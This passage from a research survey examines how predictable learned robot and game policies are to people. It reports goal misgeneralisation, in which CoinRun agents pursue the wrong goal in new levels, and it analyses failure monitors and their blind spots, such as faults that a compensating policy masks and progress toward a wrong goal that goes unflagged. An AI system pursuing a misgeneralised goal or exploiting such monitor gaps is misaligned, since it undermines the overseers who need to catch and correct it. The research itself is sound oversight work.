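Zisselman and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to play two games with and without the mask. In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and the mask hid everything except a circle one eighth as wide as the screen. The results below are averaged over ten training runs. The first three rows use human demonstrations on 100 training mazes, and the last uses recordings of a trained PPO policy from earlier research, on 200 mazes.

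| Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Masked view | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| PPO policy | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

A solved maze gives 10 points, so the policy trained on masked demonstrations solved about 64 per cent of new mazes, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on unmasked demonstrations. The second row shows that the longer recordings don't explain the difference. In the second game, heist, the player must collect coloured keys to open locks and reach a gem. Both policies again did about equally well on the training levels, and the one trained on masked demonstrations did better on new levels. Zisselman and colleagues give only learning curves for heist.

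They then had a real robot arm insert pegs into tightly fitting holes. The demonstrator steered the arm using images from cameras on its wrist, and a program masked the hole in those images. The table shows success rates after training on two shapes, a square and a star, including tests with random pixel noise instead of the mask.

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
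|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

These differences are large, even with only 24 attempts per shape. Moderate noise helped almost as much as the mask, and heavy noise spoiled the demonstrations. But masked demonstrations for the square and the star had about two and a half times as many steps as clear ones, and the peg experiment had no comparison with equal amounts of data. The researchers also steered the robot themselves, knowing what the experiment was meant to show. Part of the gain isn't specific to new shapes, since success also rose on the two training shapes.

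The masked demonstrators turned the peg through a quarter of a full circle on average, compared with 14 per cent when they could see the hole. Masking also raised the entropy of the angles they visited from 3.18 to 3.45. Less information about the task therefore led to longer and more varied movement, whereas compressed driving policies overtook less and kept their distance. Neither measure is an entropy rate, so they don't show how hard the movement was to forecast. An observer can predict the movement well if they know that the arm will sweep from left to right until the peg drops in, but not if they expect it to go straight to the correct angle.

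### Knowing enough to act

A policy often faces a new condition that it can't observe directly, such as an unknown load on a robot. *Observations Meet Actions* distinguishes the information needed to identify such a condition from the information needed to act well under it. If a robot may carry any of eight equally likely loads, identifying the load takes three bits, but choosing the right gait takes only one bit if four of the loads need one gait and the other four need another.

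In that paper, an encoder summarises the robot's recent movements through a bottleneck, and the policy acts on the state and the summary. The method matched or beat the other methods on simulated robots with changed physical parameters, used less practice, and kept its performance far outside the training range. But keeping only the one bit ties the summary to the training conditions. If a ninth load needs a third gait, the summary may not distinguish that load from the others.

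### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Bottlenecks favour the simplest rule that earns reward in training, which may not be the one the designer wanted. The best-known example also comes from CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level by default. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on these levels with PPO, then put the coin in random places. The policies still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the character reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

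In training, "run right" and "fetch the coin" earn the same reward, but only the second needs information about the coin. Suppose the coin is visible in one frame out of ten. Registering whether it is visible takes 0.47 bits per observation under a prior that ignores the past, and tracking its position takes more. RPC's forecasts would reduce the number of bits, but not to zero, because the model can't predict exactly when the coin will appear. Running right reaches the coin anyway, so these bits add no reward, and any positive penalty per bit favours the policy that ignores the coin.

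A bit penalty could even undo the usual remedy of placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved behaviour, but a policy that ignores the coin in those levels loses little reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program that only cycles through rightward moves still gets the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, mostly by bumping into it, while a trained policy got it in 59.1 per cent. If ignoring a moved coin means missing it 44.5 per cent of the time and a coin is worth 10 points, a policy that always runs right loses $0.02\times0.445\times10=0.089$ points per level on average. If tracking the coin takes five bits per level, any penalty above 0.018 points per bit makes it better to ignore the coin.

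The success of Igl and colleagues on CoinRun doesn't resolve this objection. Their new levels presumably also had the coin at the right-hand end, so a policy that had learned only to run right could have scored just as highly. No one appears to have published a test of an information bottleneck on levels where the coin has moved. A simple test would be to train policies at several bit budgets, with the coin moved in 0, 2 or 10 per cent of levels, and count how often each policy fetches a moved coin.

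### Making the right information pay

Later work has mostly changed the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once the policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The paper proves that if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, some policy meets this stopping rule and still pursues the wrong goal everywhere. A bit penalty makes training more likely to produce such a policy, because the policy can give up some return in exchange for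 using less information.

Their alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the largest regret. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary places the coin where ignoring it loses reward. If a policy observes the whole level and comes within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, it also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels. The designer also needs to be able to generate levels that expose a wrong goal, and to reward the right behaviour in them. In grid-world experiments, methods of this type were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly drawn levels, but they did not always prevent it.

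Regret-based training might also make a bottleneck safer. If the adversary moves the coin in half of the levels, a policy that ignores it loses 2.2 points per level in the example above. Ignoring the coin would then be worthwhile only if the penalty per bit exceeded 0.44 points, 25 times the earlier threshold.

Counting bits doesn't always predict which goal a policy will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, a policy learned to fetch a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Going by colour or by shape would have worked equally well in training, and neither rule obviously takes more bits. The policy chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

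Brown and Young trained agents to fetch one object, then trained some of them to fetch another, and tested them all on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For 90 per cent of unseen pairs, Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would reach more often from scores they had given each object for that agent. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of training could change which objects the agent preferred at the end.

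## Whether people can predict what a policy will do

In most of the experiments so far, a program predicted what the policy would do. People have less data and less time than a program, and they bring their own expectations.

A machine that behaves regularly can still surprise people who expect it to behave differently. Suppose a delivery robot always passes pedestrians on the left, and a pedestrian thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will pass on the right. The robot's choice has zero entropy, but its first pass gives this pedestrian 3.3 bits of surprise. A robot that chose its side by coin toss would give the same pedestrian only 1.7 bits on average.

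A robot that behaves regularly becomes easier to predict as people gain experience with it. If the pedestrian's belief is as firm as if it rested on ten earlier passes, nine on the right and one on the left, the robot must pass on the left eight times before the pedestrian thinks both sides equally likely, and 80 times before the pedestrian is 90 per cent sure of the left. A passer-by who meets the robot only once is surprised and has no later encounter in which to use what they learned.

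### Expected movements and readable movements

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable movement from legible movement, as they first did with Kenton Lee in 2013. People often treat the two as the same. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They compare this with handwriting in a diary, where friends expect the owner's everyday scrawl, although careful letters would be easier to read.

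Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. A cost $C$ gives every path a number, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest. More expensive paths are possible but exponentially less probable, in proportion to $e^{-C}$. An observer who has seen the hand move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ can then work backwards to the goal $G$:

$$P(G\mid\text{path so far})\ \propto\ P(G)\,e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}.$$

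Here $P(G)$ is the observer's prior probability for the goal $G$, and $V_G(x)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost path from $x$ to $G$. The exponent measures how much closer the hand has come to that goal. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

Suppose two bottles stand 10 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, which starts midway between them. The robot's target is the right-hand bottle, and each centimetre of path adds a penalty of one unit. The table compares a straight reach with one that first swings to the right.

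| | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position after 10 cm forward | 1.25 cm to the right | 8 cm to the right |
| Observer's probability for the right-hand bottle at that point | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Length of the whole path | 40.3 cm | 43.0 cm |

Exaggerating the reach makes the path 2.6 centimetres longer, and the observer is nearly certain of the goal after a quarter of the forward distance. But an observer who already knew the goal would consider the exaggerated path 14 times less probable than the direct one. The exaggerated reach is therefore more legible but less predictable.

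To plan such movements, Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the probability of the correct goal over its whole length, with more weight on the early part. A program then adjusts the path to raise this score, which can produce exaggerated movements even though the program has no instruction to exaggerate. When the goal is the middle of three objects, the path stays direct, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. In a scene with an obstacle, the path passes closer to the obstacle than people would expect if that makes the goal clearer. With a cost function based on squared speed, the program can keep pushing the hand outwards indefinitely, because every step raises the probability that the observer model assigns to the correct goal. The planner therefore needs a limit on the path's cost.

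The inference also requires a list of possible goals that would lead to different movements. In the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin and the end of the level were in the same place. $V_G$ was therefore nearly the same for both goals, so an onlooker could not have inferred from any movement in these levels which goal the policy had learned to pursue.

### What people expected of a robot arm

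Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moving toward one of two objects. Each of the three had a video of a direct motion and one of an exaggerated motion. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

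The direct paths matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. A score combining speed and correctness was higher for the exaggerated paths (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5). Both effects were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained about 2 per cent of the variation in each score.

For HERB, the direct reach was no more predictable than the exaggerated one. In a follow-up, five people described the path they expected HERB to take, and each gave a different answer or a different reason. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to get a grip. A planner that minimises a single cost function can't match all of these expectations. The effect on predictability was clearest for the dot.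 Dragan and Srinivasa count the human reach as a success too, but they report an adjusted p-value of 0.28, which is far from significant unless it is a misprint.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how far the dot could depart from its most efficient path. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40 units and then levelled off, with no significant fall even at 320. Many people who saw the most extreme path answered immediately, so this measure missed any later confusion. The researchers then showed 90 other people the first half of a path and asked for the goal. They were more confident in their answers for the path limited to 40 units than for the direct or most extreme path. They were also more likely to think that the most extreme path led to neither object.

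These viewers had plenty of time, since the videos in the second experiment lasted 28 seconds. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* reports a study in which people shared a workspace with a robot. They collaborated more smoothly and effectively with the robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable, and both kinds of motion worked better than motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions. The difference between legible and predictable motion was smaller than the difference between either of them and the third kind.

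All these movements came from a planner that already used a model of the observer. Reinforcement learning has no such model unless a designer adds one, and low entropy is not a substitute. Saanum and colleagues trained a walker that pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. Its gait was regular, but few people would have expected it. Familiarising people with a robot's motion helps to some extent. Dragan and Srinivasa's preliminary results showed a benefit for movements with a natural cost function, but severe limits for less natural ones.

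### Calculating the next action

A policy is simulatable if it is simple enough for an engineer who has it to calculate its next action. To get a simulatable version of a neural network, researchers often train a much smaller program to imitate it, a process called distillation. The smaller program may be a linear formula or a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to choose an action.

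Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give an example for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position $x$ and velocity $v$, the policy computes three numbers and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969x-30.830v+0.575\\ \text{coast:}&\quad -0.205x+22.592v-0.63\\ \text{push right:}&\quad -0.763x+8.237v+0.054\end{aligned}$$

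Near the bottom of the valley, at $x=-0.5$, a car rolling right at $v=0.01$ gets $-0.22$, $-0.30$ and $0.52$, so it pushes right. A car rolling left at the same speed gets $0.40$, $-0.75$ and $0.35$, so it pushes left. A person can do these six multiplications on paper but not while the car is moving. Someone who notices that the car tends to push in the direction it is already rolling can predict many of its actions at a glance.

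Testing such programs on people is expensive, so Kohler and colleagues use two substitute measures. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ because a decision tree may be long even though each decision follows only one branch. To compare policies fairly, they first rewrite each one as plain arithmetic and comparisons, without the shortcuts that let computers process many numbers at once.

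Researchers distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies and compared linear formulas, two kinds of tree, and small neural networks. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at the video game Pong. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, a game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

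Kohler and colleagues used substitutes for human participants. They argue that these are sound because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, for example that people find trees easier than formulas. This agreement supports using the substitutes to rank policies roughly, but not to predict how often a person would be right about what a policy will do. People find multiplying two numbers harder than comparing them, whereas a computer does both about equally easily.

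With a small policy, an engineer can also predict behaviour in many states at once. For example, a solver can check whether the policy would ever push the spacecraft downwards when it is close to the ground. If the solver finds no such case, this proves that the policy won't do so in any state in that region. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, such checks took longer for larger and slower networks.

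### People with a decision tree in front of them

Two studies asked people to use a distilled policy by hand. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four states. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) describe a similar test with 50 people. Both studies recorded answers, response times and trust ratings, and both conclude that people can still understand their trees. But neither paper discusses what share of the answers was correct, and neither compared the tree with another form of explanation.

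The ReShap questions also don't fit ReShap's own tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, the features in Qian and Zhao's tree, whereas ReShap's example path uses features 13, 7 and 11. The 50 participants apparently worked with Qian and Zhao's older tree, so their answers are not evidence about the new method.

A person who can trace a decision tree may still be unable to predict what the policy will do in a game. In one of Qian and Zhao's examples, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, then arrives at action 7. A neural network computes these features from the screen, and they have no names or evident meaning. Even someone who has memorized the tree can't tell the value of feature 12 by looking at the screen.

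Someone who traces a tree correctly can also mispredict the original policy. On the spacecraft task, one of ReShap's trees chose the same action as the network it imitated in 78 per cent of states, so a person who followed it correctly would be wrong about the network in the other 22 per cent. For the game RoadRunner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees chose the same action as its network in only 54.7 per cent of states, although it scored higher than the network. If the tree performs well enough, an operator can avoid this problem by running it in place of the network.

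People can predict some policies without an explanation. ReShap includes a Ms. Pac-Man policy that took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf. Anyone could predict the policy's next action after watching for a minute.

### Generalising from a few examples

Most people will never see a policy's formula, but they can see examples of its behaviour. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied how to choose a small set of states and actions, called a policy summary, from which people can work out what the policy does in other states. The best summary depends on how people reason. They might copy the action from the most similar example, or infer the policy's goal and work out which actions would achieve it.

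Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each way of reasoning and picked the examples that helped that program most. Then 147 people each saw one summary and predicted the policy's action in nine new states. In one task, the policy chose drugs for a simulated patient from six measurements, with the disease and the drugs disguised. In the other, it moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which earned or lost points. The program column gives the accuracy of the program for which the researchers chose the examples.

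| Task | Examples chosen for | People | Program | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Copying similar cases | 45% | 67% | 25% |
| Drugs | Inferring the goal | 33% | 78% | 25% |
| Grid | Copying similar cases | 38% | 78% | 20% |
| Grid | Inferring the goal | 37% | 100% | 20% |

The last row shows most clearly how a machine's forecast can differ from a person's. A program could predict the policy without error from the examples, but people who saw the same ones were wrong almost two times out of three. Some participants thought the policy was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to the colour of the tiles. However, a program given examples chosen for the other way of reasoning got only 11 to 22 per cent right in the grid, well below the human average.

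Lage and colleagues varied the task and the choice of examples. On the drug task, where 78 per cent of participants described copying similar cases, examples chosen to suit copying led to significantly better predictions. On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference. How people reasoned did seem to matter there, since the 20 who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time and the 11 who described copying were right only 27 per cent of the time. But participants chose their own way of reasoning, so the first group may have been more attentive, or may have found it easier to describe a goal because they already understood the policy.

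### Teaching with mistakes

People who misunderstand a policy may need to see their mistake corrected. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics teaching in which pupils explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution. Participants had to learn the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One delivered a package and lost points for crossing mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps. To predict the robots' paths, participants had to learn the trade-offs each robot made, such as how long a detour the first would take to avoid mud.

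All participants watched the same demonstrations and practised on the same new grids. A control group only drew the path they expected, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong path and explained the error before drawing a corrected one. Narayan took the wrong paths from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as sending the robot through mud when going around it carried a smaller penalty. Everyone who answered incorrectly saw the right path next to their own. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later.

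The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The teaching method had no significant effect on the number of correct paths in either test, or on how many points the predicted paths would have lost compared with the robot's. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, and the abstract presents this as a finding that the methods improve retention. However, this difference could easily have arisen by chance ($p=0.59$ for correct paths and $0.23$ for lost points).

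The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about ten people per group, comparing two groups reliably detects only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a change in teaching method. Participants' accuracy depended more clearly on the robot than on the teaching. They predicted the delivery robot much better than the one with the skateboard, where the trade-offs were tighter. As in the grid task of Lage and colleagues, participants who reasoned about rewards and costs tended to do best, but neither study assigned participants to reason that way.

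According to Narayan, earlier studies with more participants provide better evidence for teaching. In those studies, people predicted a robot's actions better when they received feedback on practice tests and when the lessons gradually got harder. However, their understanding of complicated policies seemed to reach a limit.

### Learning where a policy fails

Someone who can't foresee each action may still learn when to expect a failure. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2019 with people who decided whether to accept a simulated AI's recommendations. They called the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. People worked better with the system when few features described the boundary and when the system consistently erred in the same cases. The error boundary is a human counterpart to the validity envelope of Zhou and colleagues,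 who ask whether the best available forecaster can find such a boundary.

Simplicity reduces the number of explanations a person has to consider. If five yes-or-no conditions might matter for a car, such as fog or darkness, there are ten possible rules of the type "it fails in fog" or "it fails without fog", and 40 that combine two conditions. Consistency makes each experience more informative. One successful drive in fog disproves the rule that a car always fails in fog. But if the car fails on half of its drives in fog, one driver in eight will see no failure in the first three and may conclude that fog is harmless.

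Researchers in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, studied people and AI in the strategy game StarCraft and suggested that a team may do better with a simpler, less capable AI. This is plausible if people can learn the simpler system's limits. Suppose system A handles 90 per cent of cases correctly, system B 95 per cent, and a person alone 80 per cent. If nobody can tell when B will fail, the team with B stays at 95 per cent. If the person knows exactly when A will fail, takes over only then, and gets 80 per cent of those cases right, the team with A reaches 98 per cent.

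The advantage disappears if the person knows A's boundary only roughly. A person who catches half of A's failures and overrides 5 per cent of its successes brings the team to 93.1 per cent, less than B achieves alone. So a designer has to measure how well people learn the boundary before giving up performance for simplicity.

### An experiment for low-entropy policies

A fairly simple experiment could show whether policies trained with RPC, PARL, LZ-SAC or TERL are easier for people to predict.

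The driving simulator used for PARL would suit such a study, since most adults know what to expect of cars. Researchers would train policies with SAC and with each of the four methods, then select policies with similar returns and average speeds. Speeds need to be similar because PARL's cars drove more slowly on the motorway, and a slow car is easier to predict under any policy. Participants would watch short clips and mark where they expect the car to be one second and three seconds after the clip ends. In other clips, they would say as early as they can whether the car is going to take the next exit, which measures legibility.

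Each participant should see only one policy, because experience with one changes what people expect of the next. Testing participants after one, ten and fifty clips would distinguish between a policy that matches their expectations from the start and one that they can learn to predict. Comparing their forecasts with those of a neural network trained only on the same clips would show how much of the remaining error comes from the policy and how much from the human observer. Researchers should also compare people's forecasts with the simple guess that the car will keep its lane and speed. If a policy is easier to predict only because this guess has become more accurate, penalizing changes of speed and lane might achieve the same result with fewer resources.

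A study needs more participants to detect a smaller difference between policies. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, it takes about 35 people per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two policies, and about 140 per policy for a five-point difference. With five policies, the study would need about 175 people to detect a ten-point difference and 700 to detect a five-point one.

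## Monitoring and human oversight of a deployed policy

People who can predict a machine still have to notice when it goes wrong, and be able to stop it. The argument that predictable policies are easier to oversee therefore depends on four steps:

1. Someone has a correct expectation of what the policy will do.
2. When something goes wrong, the machine's behaviour departs from that expectation.
3. The person notices the departure in time, or a program detects it and alerts them.
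4. The person is able to correct or stop the machine, and does so.

If each of the four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time once the previous ones have succeeded, oversight works 66 per cent of the time. Predictable behaviour directly helps only with the first two steps. Suppose it raises both to 99 per cent, but people watch a predictable machine less closely, so the third step falls to 60 per cent. Oversight then works only 53 per cent of the time.

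Evidence is mixed on whether people can learn to predict a policy by watching it, since people who saw examples of a policy's behaviour often predicted its other actions badly. A correct expectation can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results remain valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same, and that engineers should retest the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The same applies to what an operator has learned by watching. After a software update, a month of experience with a robot may be misleading, even though the robot looks the same.

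### How regular behaviour exposes a fault

The second step has a simple statistical basis. Suppose a monitor takes a reading from a car ten times a second, and a fault raises the reading by 1 unit. Without a fault, the readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An engineer sets the alarm level so that 1 per cent of normal readings exceed it, which puts it $2.33\sigma$ above the average. The share of faulty readings that trigger the alarm is then

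$$\Phi\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma}-2.33\Big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but at ten readings a second it means six false alarms a minute. The last column therefore shows a stricter setting with one false alarm an hour.

| Normal variation $\sigma$ | Faulty readings caught, 1% false alarms | Faulty readings caught, one false alarm an hour |
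|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 2% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |

Irregular behaviour mainly delays fault detection, because a monitor can compensate for it by averaging more readings. If the readings vary independently, averaging 16 of them reduces a variation of 1 to 0.25, and the monitor then catches 95 per cent of faults at the first setting. Collecting 16 readings takes 1.6 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 50 metres. Four times the variation requires sixteen times as many readings.

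The relevant variation is the difference between the policy's actions and the monitor's forecast of them. On a mountain road, a map of the bends lets the monitor predict most of the steering, so little variation remains. Running a copy of a deterministic policy on the same inputs would reduce the variation to zero. The monitor would then detect a broken steering motor at once, but not a broken camera, because the copy would receive the same false images and choose the same wrong actions. To detect a sensor fault, the monitor needs information from a source other than that sensor.

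Some faults hardly change the behaviour that a monitor measures. If a slow puncture pulls a car to the left, a good policy steers to the right, so the car's position in the lane stays normal and the fault shows only in the steering. Similarly, the compressed policies of Eysenbach and colleagues fill in missing observations with forecasts, so a car with such a policy might drive normally for a while after its camera failed. This makes the policy more robust, but a person watching the car would take longer to notice the problem.

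### What failure monitors achieve

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel for robots that learned from demonstrations. At each decision, such a robot's policy plans its next $h$ actions, carries out the first $k$, and then plans again. Two successive plans therefore overlap for $h-k$ actions. Because the policy is random, Sentinel draws many samples of each plan and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the overlapping parts. It then adds up these distances over the run:

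$$\eta_t=\sum_{i} D\big(\text{plan}_i,\ \text{plan}_{i+1}\big).$$

In effect, $\eta_t$ measures how badly the policy's earlier plans have predicted its later ones. Sentinel raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of successful runs stay below. Agia proves that this threshold limits false alarms on runs like those used to set it. There is no such guarantee for catching failures, because that would require examples of failed runs.

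The consistency check worked well on failures in which the robot behaved erratically. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, it caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs. It also rarely mistook unfamiliar conditions for failure. When Agia changed the boxes to be unlike any in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. A monitor that measured how unfamiliar the policy's internal features were raised an alarm in all of these successful runs, while the consistency check did so in 7 per cent.

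A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for example by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44 per cent. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, which uses a video of the run and a description of the task to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together, the check and the model caught 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent rise in false alarms. The model, GPT-4o from 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that failures of this kind don't need an urgent response, which is reasonable for a stalled arm but not for a car that drifts steadily towards the wrong lane.

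On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, the two checks together caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

The compressed policies of Eysenbach and colleagues already produce a similar signal. At each step, the number of bits the observation adds measures how far the world has departed from the model's prediction. An engineer could use this number to trigger an alarm without extra computation, but Eysenbach and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments.

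*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method for monitoring a policy's internal activity. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. MIND names a feature, for instance "gripper near the bowl", only if that description is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, including in runs not used to choose the name. A simple formula then computes a score from how long each named feature has been active and how often it has switched on and off. If the score stays too high for several frames in a row, MIND raises an alarm and lists the features that contributed most.

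In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, a large policy for robot arms, MIND caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A monitor that used all of the policy's internal activity caught 95 per cent with twice as many false alarms. MIND typically detected a failure 10 steps after it began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. But unlike Sentinel, MIND needs recordings of failed runs to learn from.

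The results on a physical robot were much weaker, and the main monitors did no better than chance within the margin of error. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which captured little of each failure because the human operator stopped the attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. The best version chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm.

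An operator who receives an alarm also needs to know what has gone wrong. MIND generates a written explanation from its features, but so far the explanation is far less reliable than the alarm. With another policy, OpenVLA, it named the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the named features don't cover enough stages of the tasks.

An alarm's reliability also depends on how often the policy fails. In the $\pi_{0.5}$ simulation, the researchers moved objects so that 30 per cent of attempts failed. With 99 per cent of failures caught and false alarms on 3 per cent of successful attempts, about 93 per cent of alarms would be genuine. If the same monitor were used on a policy that fails once in a thousand attempts, only about one alarm in 31 would be genuine. Improving a policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be genuine unless the monitor improves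 as well.

### When people take over

The effect of expectations on human intervention has a formal model in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025). A supervisor compares the action they would take, $a_h$, with what they expect the robot to do. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that they take over is

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-c\Big),$$

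where $\hat\pi$ is the supervisor's mental model of the policy and $c$ is the effort of taking over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a kitchen robot that moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. If avoiding the jar has a value of 0, breaking it has a value of $-3$, and taking over requires an effort of 1, a supervisor who correctly expects the robot to hit the jar takes over with probability 0.98. One who wrongly expects the robot to avoid it takes over with probability 0.16. If the jar is plastic and hitting it has a value of $-0.5$, the first supervisor's probability falls to 0.31.

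A correct expectation helps in this model, but that is one of the model's assumptions. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people, who watched three runs of a real robot arm trying to fit a block into a box and then supervised it. The participants took over about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that supervisors have an accurate picture of the policy, and they leave the effect of inaccurate pictures to later research.

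Another study suggests that supervisors decide when to take over mainly by looking at the robot's progress. For *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues asked eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers scored every moment with a separately trained policy's estimate of how close the robot was to success. Just before a takeover, the quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same as at other times, but the estimate had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps.

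They turned this into a rule that flags a likely takeover when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. On new data, the rule flagged 61 per cent of the moments when people took over, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the quality of single actions. Neither was precise, since even with the progress rule more than four out of five flagged moments were not takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't test Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, so their results don't rule out that expectations also matter.

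Lack of progress is a sensible warning sign for a robot arm that gets stuck. It doesn't help when a policy makes steady progress towards the wrong goal, as the CoinRun policies did when they ran past the coin, or when a policy moves quickly into danger, as PARL's low-entropy car may have done on the roundabout.

In the same study, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. 30.1 per cent of takeovers left the robot farther from success than when they began. Actions during takeovers implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary human demonstrations.

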